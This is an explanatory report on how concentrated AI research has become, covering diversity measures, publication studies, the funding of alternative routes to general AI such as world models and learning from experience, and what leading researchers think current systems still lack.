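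Koch and Peterson also criticize the monoculture, but they concede that perhaps the greatest argument for it is that it is bringing the field closer to its original dream of general AI. They think this is happening because researchers concentrated on commercial tasks, not because they were given the freedom to explore.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who built widely used deep learning software, told Koch and Peterson that the field would develop new directions once the current approach stopped producing progress, but that a few billion dollars could always get a little more out of scaling. More recently, reinforcement learning and the use of extra computing power when a model is run have brought gains through changes within deep learning, so a field that has settled on neural networks can still change its methods considerably.

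### Measuring concentration

To say how concentrated a field is, it isn't enough to count the approaches in use. A field in which one approach has 97% of the papers and three others have 1% each has four approaches, but it is hardly diverse. A better measure is the effective number of approaches:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first approach's share of the papers, s₂ the second's, and so on. The sum in brackets is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is also the chance that two papers picked at random use the same approach. With four equal shares, each square is 0.0625, the sum is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9, so the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal approaches.

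| Shares of papers (%) | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 0.275 | 3.6 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

The third row covers the same papers as the second but counts the largest approach as two, which nearly doubles the effective number. Treating all neural networks as one approach therefore makes the field look far more concentrated than counting transformers and diffusion models (the programs that make pictures by removing noise) separately.

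The effective number can also fall without anyone abandoning an approach. If five approaches each produce 200 papers a year, the effective number is 5. If one of them grows to 5,000 papers while the others stay at 200, the number drops to about 1.3. Something like this happened after 2012. Some people still knew the older methods and could go back to them, but they were a small part of a much larger field.

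### What the papers show

Klinger and colleagues looked for narrowing in AI research on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication. They downloaded 1.84 million articles, up to August 2020, and picked out those on AI. They then ran a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur in the same abstracts. One group contained "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The program found 750 topics, and the researchers removed 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret.

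They calculated diversity in three ways. The first, which included the Herfindahl index, measured how evenly papers were spread over the topics. The second measured how different the topics were, and the third combined the two. By the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The second measure followed a smoother path. When they repeated the analysis with other ways of choosing papers and finding topics, they generally got a similar rise, followed by stagnation and sometimes a decline.

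The diversity of topics rose as deep learning was becoming dominant, probably because researchers were applying one method to more and more subjects. A network that analyses brain scans and one that chooses advertisements belong to different topics, although they may be almost the same program. The rise is therefore compatible with the monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe. However, Klinger and colleagues found that topics connected with symbolic AI, the older tradition based on logic and rules, were losing ground.

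Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company samples were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and GPUs, while universities did more on medicine, ethics and law. When the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each had published, companies still tended to be narrower, but the difference was often too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These prestigious universities may therefore be closer to the big companies than to the rest of academia.

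Klinger and colleagues first posted their study in 2020, so it is now dated. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, June 2026) covers more recent years, using keywords extracted from 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning, language and vision. The number of papers with a keyword containing "language model" stayed below 340 a year until 2022, then reached 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models rose from almost none before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025. At the three general machine learning conferences, language models had overtaken older leading topics by 2025.

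Older topics persisted. Papers on reinforcement learning, including those under related labels, grew from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Because the conferences also grew, from 2,445 papers to 19,800, this was about 6% of the total in both years. NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, continued to publish many papers on optimisation and several other established subjects. Older subjects did worse at ACL, a conference on language. Machine translation, once one of its main topics, peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and later levelled off.

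The measured size of the shift depends on which labels are counted. The 3,720 papers with "language model" in a keyword were about 19% of the 2025 total, but only 1,296, or under 7%, had the exact label "large language models". By either count, most papers were not labelled as work on language models. They may still have used the same basic method, since diffusion models are also neural networks, and much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning may come from work on training language models. State space models, an alternative to the transformer's way of processing long texts, appeared as a keyword in only 42 papers in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban left out workshops, where new ideas often appear first, so they may have missed some small alternatives.

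In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared computer science with four other disciplines, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They counted how often each scientific term appeared in each paper, then calculated the distance between randomly chosen pairs of papers. A distance of 0 means two papers use the same terms equally often, and 1 means they have no terms in common. They defined a discipline's topic diversity in a given year as the average of these distances.

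In computer science the average fell by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 and about 0.0011 a year afterwards. In mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences it fell by less than 0.0003 a year up to 2022, once Bekkerman and colleagues had removed standard phrases about licences and authors' roles from the biomedical papers. Computer science was therefore narrowing about seven times as fast as any of the others over that period, though its total fall over the decade was only about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the field's growing concentration on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Researchers' use of chatbots can't have started the decline, because it began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

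This is weaker evidence about AI itself, because AI is only part of computer science. If AI's share of computer science papers rose from 20% to 50%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%. Measured diversity would probably fall even if AI research stayed as varied as before. Some of the decline may also come from a more standard format, because the proportion of computer science papers with the same five sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55% over the decade.

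All these studies count each paper equally, whether it describes a student's experiment on one chip or a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Computing power is probably much more concentrated than papers are. If four approaches had equal numbers of papers but one used 97% of the computing power, the effective number of approaches would be 4 by papers and about 1.1 by computing power. Computing power is probably the better guide to which approach will produce general AI first, unless general AI requires a new idea.

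No one can count the research that companies keep private, either. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their data may exclude results that firms chose not to disclose, and Koch and Peterson note that leading laboratories such as OpenAI only occasionally submit their papers for publication. The field could be more concentrated than it looks if companies are mostly enlarging the same models, or less concentrated if they are trying alternatives. If Google puts half its effort into innovation, as Demis Hassabis says, these counts may miss much of that work.

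## Which other routes to general intelligence are being tried, and with what backing?

By late 2026, at least five start-ups had each raised more than $1 billion to look for a better approach than building larger language models. They want to build AI that predicts physical events, learns without human text, needs far less data or does its own research. Journalists call many such companies "neolabs". According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many neolabs, whose stated mission is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. The founders therefore share the leading companies' goal but reject part of those companies' method.

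An approach is a separate route to general AI only if it could succeed without the others. Most of the well-funded alternatives still train neural networks on the usual chips, so they may be less separate than their founders suggest.

### Predicting events instead of words

A world model is a program that represents a physical scene and predicts how it will change. Experts told Tech Brew (2025) that the term is vague and not new. The term covers programs that generate a place someone can walk around in, and programs that predict only the features of a scene that matter for a decision.

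Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of the second kind. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded the Paris-based Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His main argument is that they can't really reason or plan because they have no model of the world.

AMI's starting point is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun published in 2022. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to predict where a bouncing ball will go but not the ball's exact texture. A video frame with a million pixels contains three million colour values, and most of them are like the texture: hard to predict and irrelevant. A JEPA therefore uses one network, the encoder E, to compress each frame into a much shorter list of numbers.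 Another network, P, predicts the list for a later frame from the list for an earlier one. Training reduces the error

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the earlier frame, y is the later one, a is any action in between, such as braking, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. Since the formula compares lists and not pictures, the encoder can leave out the texture and keep the ball's position and speed. However, a useless encoder that gave every frame the same list would also bring the error to zero, so researchers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

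A system can use a trained model to plan. The car's software uses the model to predict the results of braking, swerving and driving on, then chooses the action whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

The published results are modest so far. In December 2025 LeCun and some of the engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a model for images and language with 1.6 billion parameters. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it was about as good at visual understanding as the best models with 2 billion parameters and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the idea behind JEPA but showed that current models were still brittle. A later paper extends JEPA to more than one timescale. French Tech Journal (2026) notes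 that the paper's five authors all gave AMI as their affiliation, whereas most of the team's earlier work had ties to previous employers such as Meta.

Investors backed AMI Labs before it had results. In March 2026 the company announced a $1.03 billion round (*Official launch*, 2026), about twice what its founders had planned to raise, with Nvidia among the backers. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, when it had about a dozen employees and no product. It planned to grow to 50 researchers within six months. In late 2025 LeCun predicted that world models would replace language models as the dominant design within three to five years, so it should be clear by the end of 2030 whether he was right.

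World Labs builds the other kind of world model. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, co-founded it in 2024, and its first product, Marble, creates three-dimensional scenes that people can download. The company had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for about $8.2 billion in shares. Li explained that the company needed to get "closer to the hardware", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. A world model can evidently be a good business without being a step towards general AI. Smaller firms are using them for narrower purposes, including Overworld, which builds worlds for video games, and Causal Labs, which works on weather prediction (Fortune, 2026).

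### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo, thinks AI should learn mainly from its own trial and error. He and the computer scientist Richard Sutton predicted in a paper on the "Era of Experience" that agents would gain superhuman abilities this way, and that experience would eventually far outweigh the human data used to train today's systems. Such agents would keep adapting for months or years after release and use world models to predict the consequences of their actions, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

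Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do without pretraining, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Huang and Lin, who work for one of its investors. Most developers use reinforcement learning only to refine a pretrained model. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that has been very useful but can't last.

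The best evidence for his view is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. It taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), so it didn't need human games to reach superhuman play. A system that learns only from people may also pick up their mistakes.

Board games are unusually easy to learn this way, though. A reinforcement learning program tries to maximise its expected total reward, which researchers often write as

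G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 arriving 100 steps after the first is worth about 0.37, and one arriving 1,000 steps after it is worth about 0.00004. Setting γ closer to 1 preserves the distant reward, but the program must then identify which of a thousand actions earned it. A game of Go lasts a few hundred moves and ends in a clear result, and a computer can simulate millions of games perfectly. A medical discovery, by contrast, may take years, and nobody has a perfect simulation of a human body. Ineffable plans to train its agents in simulated environments, so its prospects depend heavily on how realistic those simulations can be and whether skills learned in them carry over to the real world.

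Ineffable raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia and Google in April 2026, at a valuation of about $5 billion. It had no product in June. In September it confirmed six senior hires, whom it calls cofounders. Four of them had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind.

### Writing programs and learning from less data

In program synthesis, a computer writes a short program that fits a few examples. Given the pairs 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 10 → 21, it might find "double the number and add one", which also works for numbers outside the examples. François Chollet's company Ndea is pursuing this approach. Program synthesis is attractive because a person can read and check the program, and because three examples may be enough where a neural network might need thousands.

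The difficulty with program synthesis is the size of the search. With 20 possible instructions, there are about 10 trillion (20¹⁰) programs of ten instructions. One remedy is to train a neural network to suggest likely instructions. If it could narrow the choice to three at each step, only about 59,000 (3¹⁰) programs would remain. But a neural network that makes good suggestions in every subject would need much of the general knowledge that language models have, so program synthesis may come to rely on those models.

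Flapping Airplanes, a start-up whose founders include two brothers from Stanford, also wants AI that learns from less data. One of them has said that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to put to use in the economy, which is more a slogan than an estimate. UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation* relays a report that the company raised $1 billion nine months after its launch, on top of $180 million at the start. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, gives the same figures for what is evidently the same company and says it has nothing to sell. The work it has described publicly is software that keeps graphics chips busy more of the time, which would also help the dominant approach.

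### Directions that academics propose

In July 2025, the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers in North America, published *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a report by Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) on possible successors to today's methods. They held discussions with senior AI researchers and chose six directions. Each had to be possible but not necessarily likely, and to come with some idea of how to achieve it.

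Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic AI. For example, a network could read a messy photograph of a form, and a logic program could then prove that the form breaks a regulation. Joining the two is hard because what a network has learned is spread across a vast number of weights, and rules are hard to extract from them. Training them together is also hard. A network improves through small adjustments, but these usually don't change whether a logical statement is true or false, so the result doesn't show which adjustments would help. Researchers are trying to design systems in which both parts can be trained together. For now, much of the work adds to the dominant approach, either by letting language models use symbolic tools or by using logic to filter their errors.

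Embodied AI learns through a robot's cameras, joints and sense of touch, or in a realistic simulation. Jensen and colleagues think that handling objects could teach a machine more about cause and effect than reading about them. But robots learn slowly, break, and can hurt people while experimenting, and skills learned in simulation often fail in the real world.

Neuromorphic computing copies the structure of nerve tissue in hardware and puts memory and calculation close together, which saves energy. It continues the work on spiking networks, which ordinary chips have held back. Neuromorphic chips are now on sale, but their results can vary between runs and between machines. The field is small and has few standard benchmarks. Young researchers may hesitate to enter it because they would have to learn neuroscience, physics and electrical engineering.

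Quantum AI is the most speculative direction. Quantum computers might speed up some kinds of search and simulation, but some commercial machines have only thousands of physical qubits, their basic units, and need many of them to correct errors. Human-centred AI would build in social understanding from the start so that systems work with people instead of replacing them. It differs from the leading companies' approach mainly in its goal. Multi-agent AI divides work among specialised agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a critic. Developers can build all these agents from language models, so multi-agent AI isn't necessarily an alternative to language models.

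Jensen and colleagues argue that a shift to some new paradigm is "virtually inevitable", because earlier paradigms also looked final at their height. That is a reasonable guess from history, but it doesn't show that the shift will come before general AI. They also argue that governments supported neural networks for decades without knowing they would succeed, as part of a deliberately varied portfolio, whereas companies tend to prefer what already works. The billion-dollar start-ups weaken this second argument a little, though few private investors are likely to wait several decades.

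### Variety inside the large companies and in China

Large companies are trying several of the same ideas. Axios' *AI's next act* (2025) reported that Google and Meta were developing world models for robots and for more realistic video, and that OpenAI thought better video models might lead to a world model. Nvidia has a family of world models called Cosmos. If world models turn out to be essential, the companies that dominate language models will already have done some work on them, and they could use their existing chips to catch up. When these companies try several approaches, someone is more likely to find a route to general intelligence, but the number of organisations that control one doesn't increase.

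Some researchers leave because they want to work differently. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three colleagues. It is building AI agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to plan new ones, beginning with machine learning. UA.News' *Jeff Dean's AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company has 43 staff and that its agents have completed more than 5,000 cycles of improving its models and infrastructure. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how large the improvements were. According to Inc. Russia, there is no evidence yet of a system that can develop stronger AI models entirely on its own. Discovery Loop is more a way to search for better methods than a rival to neural networks, and the search could lead back to the dominant method.

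Chinese researchers have also criticised language models, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of that criticism in January 2025. The criticism is weak evidence that China funds a wider range of approaches than the United States, because researchers' doubts are a poor guide to spending in both countries. Showing that China's spending is more varied would require knowing how its government and companies divide their budgets between approaches.

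The Chinese projects in the news look much like the American ones. Tencent, which builds language models, is also developing world models that incorporate physics and three-dimensional data. Osawa reports in *China's Response To Google's Genie* that the Chinese firm PixVerse announced a world model called R1 within weeks of Google's release of a similar tool. These examples show that Chinese companies are pursuing alternatives, but not that they are pursuing more of them than American companies do or spending a larger share of their money on them.

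### How much money is behind the alternatives?

| Company | What it is trying | Money raised | Investors that also supply the dominant approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Prediction in an abstract space | $1.03 billion | Nvidia |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | Nvidia, Google |
| World Labs | Three-dimensional world models | $1.23 billion | Nvidia, AMD |
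| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from less data | $1.18 billion | Nvidia (reportedly) |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research | $1.2 billion | Alphabet |

Together these five companies have raised about $5.7 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, more than 120 times as much, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results.

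The comparison makes the alternatives look smaller than they are. Only part of the capital spending goes to AI research of any kind. It pays for buildings, power supplies and chips, many of which serve ordinary business customers and some of which serve the start-ups. The start-ups' total also leaves out other neolabs, universities and the large companies' own work on alternatives. On the other hand, a start-up's billion may have to last for years and cover salaries.

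A new idea doesn't need equal funding to show promise. Researchers tested VL-JEPA, for example, with 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Showing that an idea leads to general AI takes more money. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a billion dollars would pay for a few full-sized attempts at most. The data and chips that let AlexNet win with LeNet's design came 23 years after LeNet, so a poor result from a small model might only mean that nobody has paid for a large one.

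### How independent are the routes?

The alternatives share much of their equipment and staff with the approach their developers hope to replace. The table below is a rough guide because companies keep many details private and projects within each route differ.

| Route | Chips | Gradient-based training | Transformers | Staff | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World models | Same | Yes | Often | Many from Meta and Google | Some shared tests of vision |
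| Learning from experience | Same | Yes | Possibly | Many from Google DeepMind | Games and simulations |
| Program synthesis | Partly the same | Only to guide the search | Optional | Some from large companies | Shared puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Neuro-symbolic | Same for the neural part | For the neural part | Often | Many academics | Shared tests of reasoning |
| Embodied | Same, plus robots | Usually | Often | Academics and companies | Physical trials |
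| Neuromorphic | Different | Sometimes | Rarely | Several scientific disciplines | Few standard ones |

AMI and Ineffable reject the prediction of words, but both still rely on gradient-based training, the usual way of setting a network's weights.

Ineffable also depends on a competitor for its computers. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that the company would use one of Google's largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. According to the announcement, learning from experience needs enormous computing power because the system has to generate its own data as well as learn from it. Silver's approach may therefore avoid the limits of human text but make him more dependent on chips.

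Investors and researchers also move between these routes. In August 2026 LeCun and Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Google's Gemini, joined the same venture capital fund, according to *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Vinyals then co-founded Discovery Loop, and LeCun became one of its investors. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, has raised $110 million for AI that keeps learning after release. Its system works on top of other companies' models, so its progress would depend on theirs. These ties spread ideas quickly, but they also let a few people's judgements influence several supposedly separate efforts.

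If scaling stalled, the cause would determine which routes survived. If developers ran out of useful human text, Ineffable would barely be affected, world models could keep learning from video, and a method that needed less data would become extremely valuable. If computing power became too expensive, Ineffable would suffer at least as much as the makers of language models, while neuromorphic chips and data-efficient methods would become more attractive.

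A limit on what gradient-trained networks can learn from any data would do much more damage, and would probably stop AMI and Ineffable as well as OpenAI. Program synthesis and the symbolic half of neuro-symbolic AI would have the best chance of continuing, and some neuromorphic work might continue too. Discovery Loop's agents could look for a replacement if they were already good enough to find one. All five of the billion-dollar start-ups appear to be building on neural networks, so the new money mostly hedges against a shortage of text or a badly chosen training task, rather than a failure of neural networks themselves.

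If scaling stalled, the alternatives could also lose funding. Nvidia can afford to back so many of them because it sells chips to companies that are scaling, and Alphabet funds its investments from a business that is itself spending heavily on AI. If investors concluded that scaling had failed, some might move their money to other routes, but others might give up on AI, as investors did after expert systems. The alternatives would then lose support when they were most needed, unless governments had kept funding them.

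## What do researchers think is still missing?

Researchers back different routes to general AI partly because they disagree about what today's systems lack. Some think the current approach, a large pretrained network refined by reinforcement learning, will lead to general AI if developers keep enlarging and improving it. Others think it needs a few additions, such as a way to keep learning after release. Still others think a fundamentally different approach is needed. The 76% of the AAAI's survey respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough may hold either of the last two views.

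### The present recipe is enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the current approach to be enough. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the seven things that matter in the hypothesis: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and variety, the length of training, an objective that scales, and two technical conditions about normalising the numbers inside the network. Memory and logic aren't on the list, presumably because Amodei expects models to develop them through training.

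Amodei uses "the end of the exponential" to mean the approach of "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he gave a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. His main reason is that models went from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then began to do professional work, roughly when he had expected. His prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months did less well. He says it came true at Anthropic, but thezvi calls it clearly wrong for the industry as a whole.

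Amodei's remaining doubt concerns work that nobody can easily check. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was sound. He expects skill at checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that are hard to check, and thinks models already generalise this way. He also thinks they may not need to learn on the job as people do, because they can pick up a lot from the material they are given.

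Amodei has become no less confident since. In the spring, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* reported that he had told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down." In September 2026, he called the "exponential" pace a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. His colleague Jack Clark went further in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, considers it evident that we are in the early stages of the singularity, a term for runaway technological change. Both men have a large stake in Anthropic, but people who expect the recipe to fail often have a stake in an alternative.

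### The recipe needs additions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought 100 times as much computing power would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

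He thinks models still lack reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but developers train models like the first, collecting every competition problem they can find and then generating more. This could explain why a model can pass hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

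One reply is that people learn quickly only because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, which engineers might be able to copy. He has ideas about this method but won't discuss them in public, so outsiders can't judge them. He also concedes that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make the method harder to copy.

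Andrej Karpathy listed more missing parts in his October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He compared the transformer to tissue from the brain's cortex, but saw no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, which stores new memories. He also said models have nothing like sleep, during which, he suggested, the brain works some of the day's events into long-term memory. He expected engineers to solve these problems, and guessed that in ten years leading systems would still be giant neural networks trained in much the same way as today's.

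The memory problem arises because networks store what they learn in their weights, and changing those weights to store something new tends to overwrite what was there before. Researchers first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Developers therefore do nearly all the training before release. After that, a model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, but its weights don't change when a user corrects it.

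Patel compared how much Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, stores per token in its weights and in its context window. The model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its weights hold only about 0.07 bits per token. The context window holds about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. This is why a chatbot answers questions about a chapter much better if someone pastes the chapter in. But storing this much per token also makes the window a poor substitute for lasting memory. An employee who reads 50,000 tokens a day for 250 working days reads 12.5 million tokens a year, which would take up about 4 terabytes at 320 kilobytes each.

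Researchers disagree about how hard it is to achieve continual learning, meaning learning that builds on what a system already knows. In August 2025 Amodei mentioned evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

In October 2025 Karpathy said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, "just don't work", but he soon changed his mind. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He still complained that they made wrong assumptions, didn't ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he credits the change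 to better models and their ability to stay on a task for longer. He had underestimated how useful agents could be without the parts he said were missing, such as an equivalent of the hippocampus, but he may still have been right that they were missing.

In the interview, his "decade" was an estimate of how long it would take to make agents that could work like an employee or an intern, and he described the figure as an intuition. Fortune (2025) reported it more broadly, saying he thought AGI was at least a decade away.

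### The foundation is wrong

In July 2026, Yann LeCun still considered language models a dead end because he thought they lacked a world model, but he doesn't reject neural networks. In 2021, he, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, argued that better neural networks would eventually produce every aspect of human intelligence. TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers* (2021) reports that they saw no need to combine them with symbolic AI.

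The psychologist Gary Marcus disagrees with all three. In an article for Nautilus, he repeated his long-standing view that deep learning is only one element of an intelligent machine. He thought deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences or represent causes, and would struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". *Deep learning* (2018) summarises a paper in which he identified ten limitations and argued that progress in the field might soon stall. It also describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that human-level reasoning requires explicit models of cause and effect, because data alone can't always show what causes what. For example, if people who carry lighters get more lung cancer, a program that only finds patterns might advise them to stop carrying lighters.

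### What experts disagreed about in 2019

To study these disagreements, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, before the release of GPT-3, and published the results in 2021. Fifteen of them worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked what would limit deep learning as a path to high-level machine intelligence, which she defined as performing like an average adult on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. She chose people for the variety of their arguments, so her results can't show how common each opinion was.

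The experts named 40 limitations, from weaknesses at grammar to a lack of conscious perception. Some of these may be the same problem under different names. All the experts thought deep learning was useful, and they differed mostly in how confident they were in each possibility. Optimists thought researchers might already have every basic insight they needed, and that larger networks could develop new skills such as planning. Pessimists, who often drew on their knowledge of animal intelligence, expected that essential ideas were missing and that scaling would be wasteful or impractical.

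Cremer found five questions that both sides used to support their case. The table sets these beside later developments.

| Topic | Question in 2019–2020 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively? | Very large gains on puzzles with unfamiliar rules |
| Generalisation | Does their success on new examples justify optimism? | Wider abilities, but Sutskever still considers this the main weakness |
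| Causal models | Can deep learning build compact explanations of the world, and does it need to? | Some success at working out the rules of unfamiliar games |
| Planning | Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough? | Agents that finish some programming projects alone |
| Intervention | Must a system learn by acting in a complex, real environment? | Much training by trial and error, mostly on computers |

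The optimists have been closer to right about abstraction and planning. The evidence on generalisation doesn't clearly favour either side, because how to read it depends on how different a task must be from a system's training before success counts.

### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of general intelligence a system already has. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for it, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on a century of intelligence testing. They divided intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each.

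| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing current information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
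| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, their weakest ability. Their scores for memory retrieval and speed didn't improve either, so the 30-point gain came entirely from the other seven abilities. The tests leave out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues caution that the total score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

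Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting abilities equally. A system could earn nine points for speed and none for memory storage, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. He says many models use huge context windows or search tools to "fake persistence". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises averaging, because it lets strong abilities make up for weak ones.

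One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 would then score 0, because one of its scores is 0. A single point for memory storage would raise its geometric mean to about 49%, but would raise the ordinary average only from 57% to 58%. The ten separate scores are more informative than either measure, because the average hides the missing ability and the geometric mean exaggerates the first small step towards fixing that.

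The scores are also out of date. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses figures from the 2025 table, so gains by newer models must be inferred from other evidence. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further progress there couldn't raise the total. The clearest later gains are in on-the-spot reasoning. Agents also keep track of longer tasks than they could in 2025, but this may be because they use the context window and notes better, rather than because they can store memories in their weights.

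### How claimed limitations have fared

Some claims about what deep learning can't do now look wrong. Cremer's list included an insufficient ability to build and take apart sentences by grammatical rules, but modern chatbots rarely show this limitation. Language models also easily handle "sibling", and the field did not hit a wall in 2018. Marcus could fairly reply that today's agents write and run ordinary programs, so they are no longer pure deep learning. This reply would defend his theory, but it would give little support to the inference that powerful AI was far away.

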